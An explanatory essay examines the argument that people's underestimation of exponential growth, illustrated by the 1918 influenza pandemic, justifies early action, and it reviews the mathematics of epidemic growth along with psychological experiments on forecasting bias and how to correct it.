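# Misjudging exponential growth: the 1918 influenza pandemic and the argument for early action

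## The argument, and how exponential growth works

Exponential growth is growth in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A debt at compound interest grows this way, and so do bacteria in a fresh culture and most epidemics in their first weeks. Since the 1970s psychologists have reported that people who extend such growth by intuition guess too low, often by a wide margin, a tendency they call exponential growth bias. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, is a common historical warning about reacting late to a fast-spreading threat. Together the psychology and the history supply an argument for early action:

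1. People underestimate anything that grows exponentially.
2. The 1918 influenza shows what that mistake costs.
3. So we should act now against some present threat.

Experiments can test the claim that people misjudge exponential growth. An experimenter shows someone a growing series, asks for a forecast, and compares the forecast with the calculated answer. To bear on policy, the result also has to hold for officials who have advisers, data and models. The claim about 1918 is historical and has two parts. The first is that officials delayed because they misjudged growth, which only records of what they knew and believed can settle. The second is that delay led to more deaths, which has to be tested by comparing places that acted at different points in their epidemics. The second part could be true without the first, because a city could have delayed for reasons unrelated to arithmetic and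 still had more deaths as a result.

Justifying early action requires facts about the current threat: whether it grows exponentially, how fast, whether it has started, whether the proposed action works, and what would be lost by acting if the threat never arrived. Someone can accept that people underestimate growth and that the 1918 pandemic was a catastrophe, and still have no reason to think a particular threat today is growing.

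Published versions often make only some of these steps. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022), law professors at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, go from psychology to policy. They argue that officials and voters underrate exponential risks, so the law tends to react late. Their main cases are Covid-19 and climate change, and they trace the same bias in borrowing, retirement saving and pyramid schemes. They concede that nobody can make "strong causal claims" about the bias and government policy, and that all the behavioural studies they review examined individuals. They also think it overly cautious to treat every new and fast-growing phenomenon as a threat that calls for strict regulation. They recommend closer monitoring and a larger role for experts with mathematical models.

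In *A 102-Year-Old Lesson for Fighting COVID-19*, Irwin Redlener, a physician who founded Columbia University's disaster preparedness centre, contrasts Philadelphia with St. Louis in 1918 to urge rapid measures against Covid-19. He makes no claim about how people perceive growth. In *Coronavirus*, an essay of March 2020, Pueyo argues that readers should begin social distancing that same day because the virus was coming "at an exponential speed". Pueyo also tells leaders who fear overreacting that people will thank them within two to four weeks.

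### Growth rate, doubling time and starting date

The formula for exponential growth is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(r(t − s))

N(t) is the size of the quantity at time t. Sustained growth begins on the starting date, s, when the size is N₀. The number e is a constant, about 2.718. The growth rate, r, is the proportion by which the quantity grows per unit of time. If r is 0.10 per day, a quantity of 1,000 is growing at that moment by 100 a day. The additions also start growing immediately, so the quantity grows by slightly more over a full day, about 10.5 percent.

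The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. Call it T, set e^(rT) equal to 2, and solve:

T = ln 2 / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The doubling time does not depend on N₀, so ten cases take as long to become twenty as ten thousand take to become twenty thousand.

Suppose an outbreak has 10 cases on day 0 and doubles every three days. Then r is 0.693 / 3, or 0.231 per day, which means the total grows by 26 percent over each full day. It reaches 20 on day 3, 40 on day 6, 320 on day 15 and 10,240 on day 30. A person who saw 30 new cases in the first six days, and expected five new cases a day from then on, would forecast a total of 160 for day 30, which is too low by a factor of 64.

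Real data seldom double so neatly. If a quantity rises from a to b in d days, its doubling time is d · ln 2 / (ln b − ln a). In *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment*, Siller, Elschenbroich and colleagues (2022) use the example of a large German state where the case count rose from 2,176 on 15 March 2020 to 4,366 on 18 March, a doubling time of almost exactly three days. They also calculate that over 30 days, a quantity that doubles every 30 days is multiplied by 2, one that doubles every 15 days by 4, and one that doubles every day by more than a billion.

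The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski suggests using the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth per period to get the approximate number of periods to a doubling. For the 26 percent outbreak it gives 2.8 days, which is close enough. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski also gives the example of a drop of water that doubles every minute, which would fill Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes. Ten minutes before the end, the stadium would be about a thousandth full.

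Changing the start time s shifts the whole curve earlier or later, while changing the growth rate r makes it steeper or flatter. A speed error is a wrong belief about how fast a process grows once it is under way, and a start error is a wrong belief about whether or when it begins. A forecaster can make one error without making the other.

On an ordinary graph scaled to 10,240 cases, the example looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. The curve reaches only 3 percent of the full height by day 15, and half by day 27. A viewer might conclude that something changed around day 20, although the growth rate stayed the same throughout. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the gap from 10 to 100 is as tall as the gap from 1,000 to 10,000. Every doubling adds the same height, and the series becomes a straight line that rises tenfold about every ten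 days. Kucharski recommends such graphs because the slope of the line gives the growth rate. If the outbreak slows, the line bends while the total is still rising. The drawback is that the step from 5,120 cases to 10,240 looks no bigger than the step from 10 to 20.

### Why epidemics start this way and then stop

An epidemic grows exponentially at first because infected people infect others. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, R stays roughly constant and each generation of cases is R times as large as the one before. The speed of growth depends on R and on the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Siller and colleagues give an example with an R of 1.3 and a generation time of four days. Cases therefore multiply by the fourth root of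 1.3, about 1.07, each day and double in between ten and eleven days.

The systematic review *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* collects 51 values of R for the 1918 pandemic from 24 studies. The median is 1.80 in ordinary communities and 3.82 in confined settings such as ships, military camps and schools. If the generation time was four days then too, those medians imply doubling times of a little under five days in a town and about two days in a barracks. At Camp Funston, an army camp in Kansas, more than 100 soldiers fell ill in March 1918 and the number of cases quintupled within a week, according to *The 1918 Flu Pandemic*, a short history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That is a doubling time of about three days, between the two estimates.

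At that speed, a week's delay multiplies cases by five. Teichman and Zamir cite a simulation of New York City in which distancing measures one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by the end of May 2020 from 203,261 to 41,366, almost exactly a factor of five. Measures one week later would have raised the total to about 1.4 million. Such a simulation has growth built into it, so its results illustrate the arithmetic more than they test it.

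The same compounding explains why, as Kucharski pointed out about the Alpha variant of the coronavirus in January 2021, a virus that is 50 percent more transmissible soon kills more people than one that is 50 percent more deadly. Over five generations, the extra transmission multiplies cases, and therefore deaths, by 1.5 five times, a factor of about 7.6, while the extra deadliness multiplies deaths by 1.5 only once.

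Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. If it did, the example outbreak would reach ten million cases by day 60 and exceed the number of people on Earth by day 90. As people recover with immunity, or die, each infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease, and R falls. The simplest description of this slowdown is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins almost exponentially and then levels off at a limit, K. Its growth rate is r(1 − N/K), which is close to r while N is small and falls to zero as N approaches K. The formula is N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) · e^(−r(t − s))). With the same 10 starting cases, the same r and a limit of 10,000, the exponential and logistic curves compare as follows.

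| Day | Exponential | Logistic, limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 320 | 310 |
| 24 | 2,560 | 2,040 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 5,062 |
| 45 | 327,680 | 9,704 |

On day 15 the curves differ by 3 percent, which is less than the error in most case counts. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate and still give almost no information about the limit. Teichman and Zamir raise a related difficulty for policy, which is that a new phenomenon may be hard to classify early on as exponential, linear or something else. News reports often confuse new cases per day with total cases. On the logistic curve, new cases per day peak when the total reaches half the limit, around day 30 here, and then fall, while the total keeps rising more and more slowly.

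Epidemic growth can also slow long before the disease runs out of people to infect, because governments impose measures and individuals change their habits. Forecasts can therefore be too high. On 13 March 2021 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, projected an incidence (new cases relative to population) of around 350 for 15 April. The actual figure was 162. Siller and colleagues use the case to show how much a projection depends on the assumption that the growth rate will stay constant.

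### Reported numbers run behind infections

Official counts lag behind infections. A person who catches the virus falls ill some days later, may then see a doctor and take a test, and enters the count only when the result comes through. Deaths come later still. In a growing epidemic, the count on any day therefore describes the outbreak as it was one or more doublings ago. If the delay is L days and the doubling time is T days, the true number is 2^(L/T) times the reported one. With a twelve-day delay and a three-day doubling time, the true number is sixteen times the reported number.

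By 22 January 2020, the authorities in Wuhan had counted 444 cases of COVID-19. Investigators later sorted cases by the date they began, and from this Pueyo calculated a total of about 12,000 by that day, or 27 times as many. If cases double every three days, a delay of about two weeks in counting them would produce a gap of that size.

On a logarithmic graph, a constant delay in counting cases moves the line to the right, and missing a constant share of cases lowers it. Neither changes the slope, so an incomplete or late count can still give a good growth rate if the delay and the share missed stay the same. In the spring of 2020, the share missed was changing. Confirmed US cases went from 88 on 1 March to 18,000 on 20 March, a doubling time of two and a half days, but laboratories were rapidly expanding their testing, and some of the rise came from detecting existing infections. Delay also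 makes a successful measure harder to recognise, since people who caught the virus before it took effect are still being added to the count days or weeks afterwards.

### The pandemic of 1918

In 1918 there was no test for influenza, and scientists had not yet discovered the virus. In most places the disease came in three waves: a mild one in the spring of 1918, a second from August to December that caused most of the deaths, and a third in some countries in early 1919. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, put the toll at about 50 million and thought the truth might be twice that, because many deaths were unregistered or misdiagnosed. Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, estimated 17.4 million. They compared deaths from all causes in 1918 and 1919 with deaths in neighbouring years, for 13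 countries and British India, and judged any total above 25 million unrealistic. They point out that a toll of 100 million would give India below-average mortality, although historians usually describe it as the hardest hit country. But their sample covers only about a fifth of the world's population, so they had to extrapolate for most of Asia and Africa. With 1.8 billion people alive at the time, the published estimates range from about 1 percent of humanity to more than 5 percent (Our World in Data, *The Spanish flu*, 2020). Writers who use 1918 as a warning tend to quote the higher figures. CDC and Redlener both say at least 50 million.

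In 1918 doctors had no influenza vaccine, no antiviral drug, and no antibiotic for the bacterial pneumonia that often followed and may have caused most of the deaths. Cities relied on what are now called nonpharmaceutical interventions, meaning measures other than drugs and vaccines. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), the CDC's planning document, groups them by who acts. Individuals can stay home when ill, cover coughs, wash their hands and, in a pandemic, wear masks or stay home when someone they live with is sick. Communities can keep people apart, for instance by closing schools. American cities in 1918 tried isolation, quarantine, disinfectant and limits on public gatherings, and some closed dance halls, moved court cases outdoors or ordered streetcar conductors to keep the windows open.

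## Do people underestimate exponential growth?

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people the values of a pollution index in five successive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. The economists Levy and Tasoff write in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that they know of no earlier published experiment on the subject. Before rounding, each value is e times the one before, so the growth rate is 1 per year and the index doubles about every eight months. Five years after the last observation it would reach 22,026, but most people guessed far lower.

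Wagenaar and Sagaria described the guesses with a formula. Write r for the growth rate and k for the number of steps from the last visible value to the date of the forecast:

forecast = last visible value × (α · e^(βr))^k

The parameter β is the fraction of the true growth rate that the forecaster takes into account. α measures a general readiness to name large numbers, and it raises the forecast by the same factor at each step however fast the series is growing. A perfect forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. In the 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, β for most participants was about 0.20 when the series came as numbers and about 0.04 when it came as a graph.

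Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.20 who sees the pollution index would multiply by e^0.2, or 1.22, for each year, while the series multiplies by 2.72. Their forecast for five years on would be 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or 402, and the true value is 55 times as large. Extending the last yearly rise of 93 in a straight line would give 613, which is closer. With β = 0.04, the value for graphs, the forecast is 181. People differed mainly in α, and a higher α helps a little. At α = 1.2, the forecast from numbers rises to about 1,000, still less than a twentieth of the true value.

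When participants forecast one year at a time, they applied the same multiplier at every step. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers took this as the most direct evidence that people correctly multiply by a constant factor but use the wrong one.

### Turning the series round

Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people underestimate exponential growth partly because the correct answer is so far from the numbers they are shown. When the pollution index is reversed, it falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the correct forecast for five years later is 3. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 falling series of this kind, allowed half a minute for each, and told them not to use formal mathematics. One group forecast the value for 1980.

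These students did much better. The median student's β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the group gave essentially correct forecasts. With typical values for the median student (α = 0.92, β = 0.65), the forecast for the reversed index is about 10 instead of 3, which is too high by a factor of less than four. For the rising series, the forecast was too low by a factor of 55. Only the weakest quarter did not improve, with β still between 0.2 and 0.3. A second group was asked when a series would reach a certain level, and did better still. The correct year was always 1980, and even the weaker students answered 1980 or 1982.

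Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that falling series are easier to forecast because most of the fall has already happened by the time the forecaster sees the numbers, and the series cannot go below zero. In a rising series, the answer is far larger than any number shown. They compare forecasting a rising series to a test of strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which cannot show who is stronger because nobody can lift it. If they are right, the β of 0.20 reflects the difficulty of the task more than any fixed fraction of growth that people can register.

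Graphs showed a similar but smaller difference. Timmers and Wagenaar drew 72 figures, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked 27 students which curve would reach the edge of the figure first. Both curves always reached it at the same point, but the students picked the falling curve 67 percent of the time. The preference was strong for steep curves and absent for the two gentlest growth rates, 0.1 and 0.2 per step. Most epidemics grow at close to those gentler rates per day.

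Experience with growth improves people's estimates, but only somewhat. In the 1975 experiment it mostly raised α, so experienced people gave higher estimates without responding much more to the growth rate. A psychologist later asked Canadians and Israelis to estimate future prices from a given inflation rate. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis, who had recently lived through far higher inflation, missed by a clearly smaller margin. The difference remained in a second experiment after Israel had changed its currency, which took a zero off every price, so familiarity with prices that have many digits is probably not the whole explanation.

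### What counts as the right answer

All these figures depend on comparing the guesses with a correct answer, and the 1975 paper's answer for the pollution index was about 13 percent too high. In 2022 Hamann objected that the paper gave it as 25,000. The series is e^x, so its tenth value is e^10, or 22,026, the figure that Timmers and Wagenaar printed in 1977. The difference hardly matters for a forecast of 402, but it does matter for accurate ones. An answer of 21,000 is 16 percent below 25,000 but 5 percent below 22,026.

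Even 22,026 is too exact, because participants saw rounded numbers from which they could reasonably have calculated other answers. Extending the average growth rate from 3 to 148 gives about 19,300 in the tenth year. Using only the last step, from 55 to 148, gives about 20,900, and using the step from 7 to 20 gives about 28,200.

A larger uncertainty is whether the series is exponential at all. A fourth-degree polynomial, which adds a constant to multiples of x, x², x³ and x⁴, runs exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and reaches 4,353 in the tenth year. In 1977 the psychologist Jones proposed that people fit the simplest polynomial that matches the values they have. If he was right, low forecasts come from a reasonable choice of curve, and people who see more values should forecast higher, because more values call for a polynomial of higher degree.

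Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in 1978 with 128 psychology students at Leiden. The students saw the same stretch of growth described by three, five or seven values and had twenty seconds to forecast how it would continue. For the slowest series, the correct forecast was 8,103. If the students had extended the simplest curve through the values, as Jones's account implies, they would have forecast 737 from three values, 2,625 from five and 4,035 from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers expected forecasts to fall as the number of values rose, because they thought people look at the gaps between neighbouring values, which shrink as the values crowd together. The results supported them, with lines fitted to the answers implying forecasts of roughly 780 from three values, 440 from five and 320 from seven. Jones's account therefore fits the first group well but not the other two.

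The fitted β in this experiment was even lower than in 1975. It was 0.07 for the students who saw five values, 0.03 for those who saw seven, and slightly below zero for those who saw three. In effect, the five-value group roughly tripled the last number they saw, whatever the growth rate, when they should have multiplied it by anything from 55 for the slowest series to about 600 for the fastest. Wagenaar and Timmers had already found that more observations made forecasts worse when growth was shown without numbers. That work included their experiments on duckweed spreading across a pond, published in 1979.

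The wording of the 1978 question is ambiguous. Students read that the five observations came from the last five years, then had to give the value after another five. If the observations are yearly, the answer is 22,026, but the model uses four steps and gives 8,103. This ambiguity doesn't explain the low forecasts, since the more literal yearly reading makes them look even lower. The fourth-degree curve doesn't explain them either, because it gives 4,353 for the pollution index, more than ten times the forecast of 402.

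The finding that people underestimate exponential growth holds up, but the size of the error is in doubt. The original experiments gave small groups of Dutch students twenty or thirty seconds per problem and told them to guess. Each value in the rising series was between 2.7 and 5 times the one before, which is steeper per step than almost anything outside a laboratory. The claim that people grasp only a fifth of exponential growth rests on their performance on that particular task.

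### Compound interest in a national sample

Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans with questions about money. Respondents read about two assets, one growing at a given interest rate, and had to work out what would make their values equal. They were paid for accuracy on ten questions. They answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

Levy and Tasoff think the 1975 formula is wrong in an instructive way. It implies that people go wrong from the very first step, before there is any compounding to neglect, yet three quarters of their sample got one-period questions exactly right. The formula also has no place for the person who simply adds the same interest every year, and about a third of the sample did just that. They replaced it with a single number, accuracy, written here as a. With a constant interest rate i over T periods, the perceived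 value of one dollar is

(1 + a·i)^T + T·(1 − a)·i

This gives the correct compound interest when a is 1 and simple interest, which grows in a straight line, when a is 0. For values in between, it is as if part of the interest went into an account that compounds and the rest was set aside and earned no interest.

One hundred dollars at 10 percent interest for twenty years becomes $673. A person with an accuracy of 0 expects $300, the simple-interest total. A person with an accuracy of 0.6, the median in the sample, expects $401. The 1975 formula with α = 1 and β = 0.20 gives $146, which is less than simple interest. The median American underestimates the twenty-year total by a factor of 1.7, while the forecaster in the 1970s experiments underestimates it by a factor of 4.6 and the pollution index by a factor of 55. All of these are cases of exponential growth bias, so a writer can make the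 bias look large or small by choosing among them.

About a third of the sample had an accuracy of 0, and 96 percent scored below 1. The 96 percent figure is less serious than it sounds, because Levy and Tasoff report considerable measurement error in the individual scores, and a single slip puts someone with sound arithmetic below 1. Such errors less easily explain the third who scored 0, and Goda and colleagues found about the same proportion in another representative sample in 2015. Accuracy had no correlation with age or education. Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with compounding. On questions about regular payments into a savings account, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments.

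The errors found in the two research programmes even run in opposite directions when something shrinks. Someone who ignores compounding thinks that an asset losing 10 percent a year for five years has lost half its value, when it has lost only 41 percent. Levy and Tasoff's data show this error, which makes the estimate of what remains too low. The Dutch students' estimates for a falling series were too high. They could not have been extending a straight line, because a line through 1,097 and 403 goes below zero within a year. Researchers seem to have given two different mistakes the same name. People who are given a percentage add where they should multiply, and people who are given a column of numbers multiply, but by a factor too close to one.

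Both mistakes lead to low forecasts of rising quantities, and the one about percentages is associated with worse finances. In the national sample, an accuracy of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55 to 90 percent more accumulated assets among people of similar income, education and age. The economists Stango and Zinman had earlier found, in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983, that people who made larger errors on an interest question carried more short-term debt and saved less. These are correlations, and people who misjudge interest may also manage money badly in other ways. But the results suggest that the error persists outside the laboratory, in decisions that people have good reason to get right.

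### Do people know that they are guessing badly?

How much the bias affects public decisions depends a good deal on whether people notice it. Ministers who know they cannot extrapolate an epidemic will ask an epidemiologist. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, measured this kind of self-knowledge in money. In late 2011 they gave 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California 32 questions about growing assets, without calculators. One question, drawn at random, determined the payment. An exact answer earned $25, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 50 percent.

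Before giving their final answers, the students said how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average. The correct answer guaranteed $25, so it was worth $13.67 to the average student, and more to anyone who disliked risk. On average, the students offered $5.70. By this measure, 86 percent of them were overconfident, and the worst performers tended to be the most overconfident.

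A low bid could also come from reluctance to spend money in an experiment. Levy and Tasoff tried to guard against this by requiring every student, before starting, to work out that someone who expected to earn $9.50 unaided should bid $15.50. If that example influenced anyone, it should have raised their bids.

The students also overvalued a spreadsheet. They bid $4.59 on average to use it, but it did not significantly improve their results. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found much the same with a pocket calculator in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. Their participants, business students with a good knowledge of finance, answered 14 questions about investments and savings plans twice, first without a calculator and then with one. After each answer they estimated the probability that it was within 10 percent of the correct value, and in the first round they also said what they would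 pay for the calculator.

The design separates arithmetic errors, which a calculator fixes, from errors that remain because the person did not know what to calculate. The questions ran from a single investment, where any business student should know the formula, to a savings plan with a payment every year, where most would not. The participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their unaided answers. They also paid too much for the calculator on average, and their bids were barely related to how much it helped them. They wanted it most for questions that felt hard, and those were often the ones where they did not know what to type in.

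Across the two experiments, people undervalued being told the answer and overvalued a tool for finding it themselves. A government official might similarly ask for a dashboard instead of asking the modeller, but neither experiment included officials, and students betting a few dollars are in a very different position from ministers in a cabinet meeting. There is also some contrary evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Schonger and Sele, people who were asked directly knew that exponential growth tends to be underestimated, but they still underestimated it.

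### Noisy graphs and the wrong curve

Most people see exponential growth in news graphs, where real data scatter around the curve. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) showed 521 people scatterplots and asked them to extend the trend by pointing or typing a number. They varied the trend (linear or exponential), the vertical axis (ordinary or logarithmic) and the amount of noise. People extended straight lines precisely and almost without bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth. They did so whether they pointed or typed, so difficulty with naming large numbers cannot be the whole cause.

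To explain the pattern, Ciccione and colleagues compared the answers with those of an ideal observer, a calculation of how someone would answer if they made the best possible use of the data. The answers fit a version with an added bias, in which the observer occasionally mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve. In a quadratic, the quantity grows with the square of time. Both curves bend upwards and look alike over a short stretch, but they diverge later.

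An outbreak that starts with 10 cases and doubles every three days has 40 cases on day 6 and 160 on day 12. The quadratic through those three points gives 370 cases on day 18, when the true number is 640, and 1,060 on day 30, when it is 10,240. A person who extrapolates this way has noticed the acceleration, but their forecast for day 30 is still too low by a factor of about ten. This is a more modest version of Jones's 1977 idea. The 1978 students who saw only three values also made forecasts close to the quadratic through their three values.

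People underestimated growth less when they knew more mathematics, when the graph had a logarithmic axis, and when the points lay exactly on the curve. The last result means that some of the error comes from the difficulty of recognising a curve through scattered points, and an expert given the same points would have some of that difficulty too.

### Understanding a curve and extending it

People may understand a process and still forecast it badly. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (Said and Fischer, 2021) tested this on 511 people recruited online. The participants followed three imaginary bacteria cultures that shrank at an accelerating pace. For eight time points they predicted the number of bacteria and then saw the true figure, and for five more they predicted without feedback. They also picked, from six drawings, the one that best showed how the culture developed.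 Two were straight lines, two were bell-shaped, and two had the correct shape, but only one of those had the correct slope.

Psychologists who study how people learn such relationships usually treat a poor extrapolation as a sign that the person memorised examples without grasping the rule. Said and Fischer found that more than a third of the people this criterion would class as memorisers chose the drawing with the right shape and slope. Random guessing would succeed one time in six, and their second experiment showed that lucky guesses did not explain the result. People may see the curve correctly but fail to turn it into numbers, perhaps because having to build each prediction on the last overloads working memory.

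They measured error relative to the true value, so the same absolute error counts for more when the true value is small. The average error was 0.30 for the gentlest culture and 8.86 for the steepest, but this doesn't necessarily mean people were much worse at judging the steepest one. By the last time point, the gentlest culture still has about 765 bacteria and the steepest has 34, so a guess that is 300 too high counts as an error of 0.4 for the gentlest and almost 9 for the steepest.

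Their processes declined rather than grew, and choosing among six drawings is easier than producing a forecast. Still, the finding weakens an inference often made in the argument for early action, that an official who names too low a number for next month doesn't understand that the epidemic is accelerating. The official may understand this, and that may be enough to decide whether to close the schools.

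### When a low forecast is sensible

Outside the laboratory, growth levels off. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, remark that most or all familiar examples of exponential growth have a limit. People who have often seen fast growth slow down have learned something true, and may apply it in psychology experiments.

Forecasting researchers have found that people tend to give damped forecasts, expecting a trend to weaken instead of continuing at its past rate. They underestimate rising trends and overestimate falling ones, and the Dutch students made both errors. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) cites Harvey and Reimers (2013) for the point that damping can be a reasonable strategy, since many growth processes that look exponential are the early part of a logistic curve.

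How reasonable damping is depends on the distance to the limit and on how far ahead one is forecasting. Suppose the outbreak now follows the logistic curve with a limit of 10,000 cases, and two forecasters look at it on day 15, when there are 310 cases. One assumes that cases will keep doubling every three days. The other damps the forecast to half the growth rate, so that cases double every six days.

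| Forecast for | Actual (logistic) | Constant growth rate | Half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 24 | 2,040 | 2,480 | 877 |
| Day 45 | 9,704 | 317,440 | 9,920 |

For the next nine days the first forecaster is much more accurate, and the damped forecast misses more than half the cases. A month out, the damped forecast is almost exactly right and the first forecaster's is too high by a factor of more than thirty. Neither forecaster could have known on day 15 how far away the limit was. A hospital that used the damped forecast to plan next week's beds would have far too few, but the same forecast might be the best number available to a ministry planning next year's budget.

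The experiments weaken this defence of low forecasts. The researchers told participants to assume that nothing would limit the process. Timmers and Wagenaar's question began "If nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Some participants may have ignored this condition out of habit, but someone who expects growth to slow eventually should forecast the first step nearly correctly and fall behind later. The participants who forecast year by year used the same low multiplier at every step. Levy and Tasoff's respondents came closer to the sensible pattern. Their one-period answers were mostly exact, and their errors grew with the number of periods. But the question they answered was about a savings account with a fixed interest rate, which has no limit to anticipate.

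Damping is therefore a fair reason to make low long-term forecasts of real processes, but it does not explain tripling the last number on the page when the answer is 600 times as large.

### Forecasting Covid-19 in March 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people were forecasting real exponential growth with an unknown limit. On 28 March 2020, Fansher and colleagues recruited 1,198 Americans online and showed them the weekly totals of confirmed US cases for the previous five weeks, as a line graph, as a table or in the text of a news article. They forecast the total three, six and nine days ahead and rated their confidence. Over three experiments, with 1,565 people in the analysis, those who read tables forecast more accurately than those who saw line graphs, but were less confident. This matches the 1975 finding that β is lower for graphs than for numbers, in a different country and during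 a real epidemic.

Fansher and colleagues removed 400 of the 1,198 people because they forecast that the cumulative total would go down, which is impossible. Most of those forecasts were below 1,000, when the total already stood at around 100,000. Many of these people had presumably misread the question, and some may have been thinking of new cases per day. Including them would have made the public look far worse at forecasting, for a reason that has little to do with exponential growth.

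At the high end, Fansher and colleagues excluded any forecast of more than ten times the latest total, a cutoff of about a million cases. This removed a handful of extreme answers, which went as high as 40 million. But if cases had kept growing at the pace of early March for nine more days, the total would have multiplied by about eleven, so the cutoff would also have excluded a forecast that extended the curve perfectly.

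Extending the early growth perfectly would have overestimated the number of cases on 8 April. Fansher and colleagues open their paper by noting that the United States had 75 cases on 1 March and 7,038 on 18 March, and asking how many it would have on 25 March, 1 April and 8 April. Cases doubled every 2.6 days between the first two dates. At that constant rate, they would have reached about 46,000, then 297,000, then 1.9 million. The actual count on 8 April was roughly 400,000.

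A person who answered the puzzle with half a million would have shown exponential growth bias by the standard of the 1975 experiment, but would have been close to the correct number. The answer would have been right for reasons no one could have checked from a table, such as how quickly laboratories were expanding testing and how many Americans were about to stay at home. Expecting growth to slow in April partly meant expecting other people to be alarmed enough to change their behavior.

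## How to correct a growth estimate, and what correction changes

Anyone who knows the rate at which a quantity grows exponentially can calculate its future size. Few people who read about an epidemic do this, so researchers have looked for ways to improve their guesses. A writer can state the growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage, ask readers to forecast in short steps, draw the graph on a logarithmic axis, or teach readers about exponential growth first. Most of the experiments date from 2020. Little work had combined their findings when Berg (2022), a health researcher at the University of Stavanger, began a review.

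### Doubling times instead of percentages

In late March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students of law, medicine, architecture and other subjects outside the exact sciences about an imaginary outbreak in a country with 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Cases would grow by 26 percent a day without measures, and by 9 percent a day with measures such as hand-washing and social distancing. One group had to estimate, without a calculator, the number of cases after 30 days.

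At 9 percent a day, the number of cases multiplies by about 13.3 over 30 days, to 12,923. At 26 percent, it multiplies by about 1,026, to 999,253. The faster rate is not quite three times the slower one, but it leads to about 77 times as many cases. A second group read about the same outbreak in terms of doubling times, which were three days without measures and eight days with them. Because these doubling times are rounded, the correct answers change slightly, to 997,376 and 13,105.

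| Question | Correct answer | Median guess, growth rates | Median guess, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

For the fast outbreak, students who read growth rates made a median guess of 15,000 cases, which is what growth of 9.5 percent a day would produce. The typical student therefore expected the uncontrolled epidemic to grow roughly as the controlled one would. The guess was not much better than a straight-line estimate, since adding the same 253 cases every day gives 8,571. Students who read doubling times guessed 256,000, which amounts to about eight doublings instead of ten and is still too low by a factor of four. With doubling times, the share of students who guessed too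 low fell from 90 to 67 percent for the fast outbreak and from 65 to 41 percent for the slow one.

Part of the gain comes from easier arithmetic. Hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their head, but a patient person can work out that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. The improvement doesn't show that students who read doubling times understood exponential growth better, but it does make the wording useful to newspapers. Readers given only a percentage can convert it to a doubling time with the rule of 72. Schonger and Sele want schools to teach the rule. They also suggest that regulators consider requiring lenders to state doubling times, because an annual percentage rate is probably not enough.

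### How much slower growth saves

A government considering measures needs to know how many cases they would avoid. In the growth-rate version, the answer is 999,253 − 12,923, or 986,330 cases. The median answer from students who read growth rates was 8,600, less than a hundredth of the correct number. With doubling times the median was 82,000, and 87 percent of students still underestimated the number. Schonger and Sele call this mitigation bias, the tendency to underestimate the effect of a lower growth rate.

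Some mitigation bias follows directly from exponential growth bias, since a person who expects 15,000 cases cannot think that hand-washing will prevent 986,000. To test whether exponential growth bias explained all of it, Schonger and Sele compared each student's estimate of the cases prevented with the gap between that student's own two forecasts. Among students who were asked about cases prevented first, the fitted estimate was 37 percent of the gap when they were given growth rates and 14 percent when they were given doubling times. Doubling times raised the forecasts much more than they raised the estimates of cases prevented.

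The order of the questions made a large difference. When students forecast both outbreaks before estimating the saving, the fitted figures rose to 69 and 81 percent. The groups were small, at 35 to 50 people each, and Schonger and Sele left out anyone whose estimate of the saving exceeded their forecast for the fast outbreak, which lowers the percentages somewhat. But the remedy requires only forecasting the epidemic with and without the measure, writing both numbers down, and subtracting.

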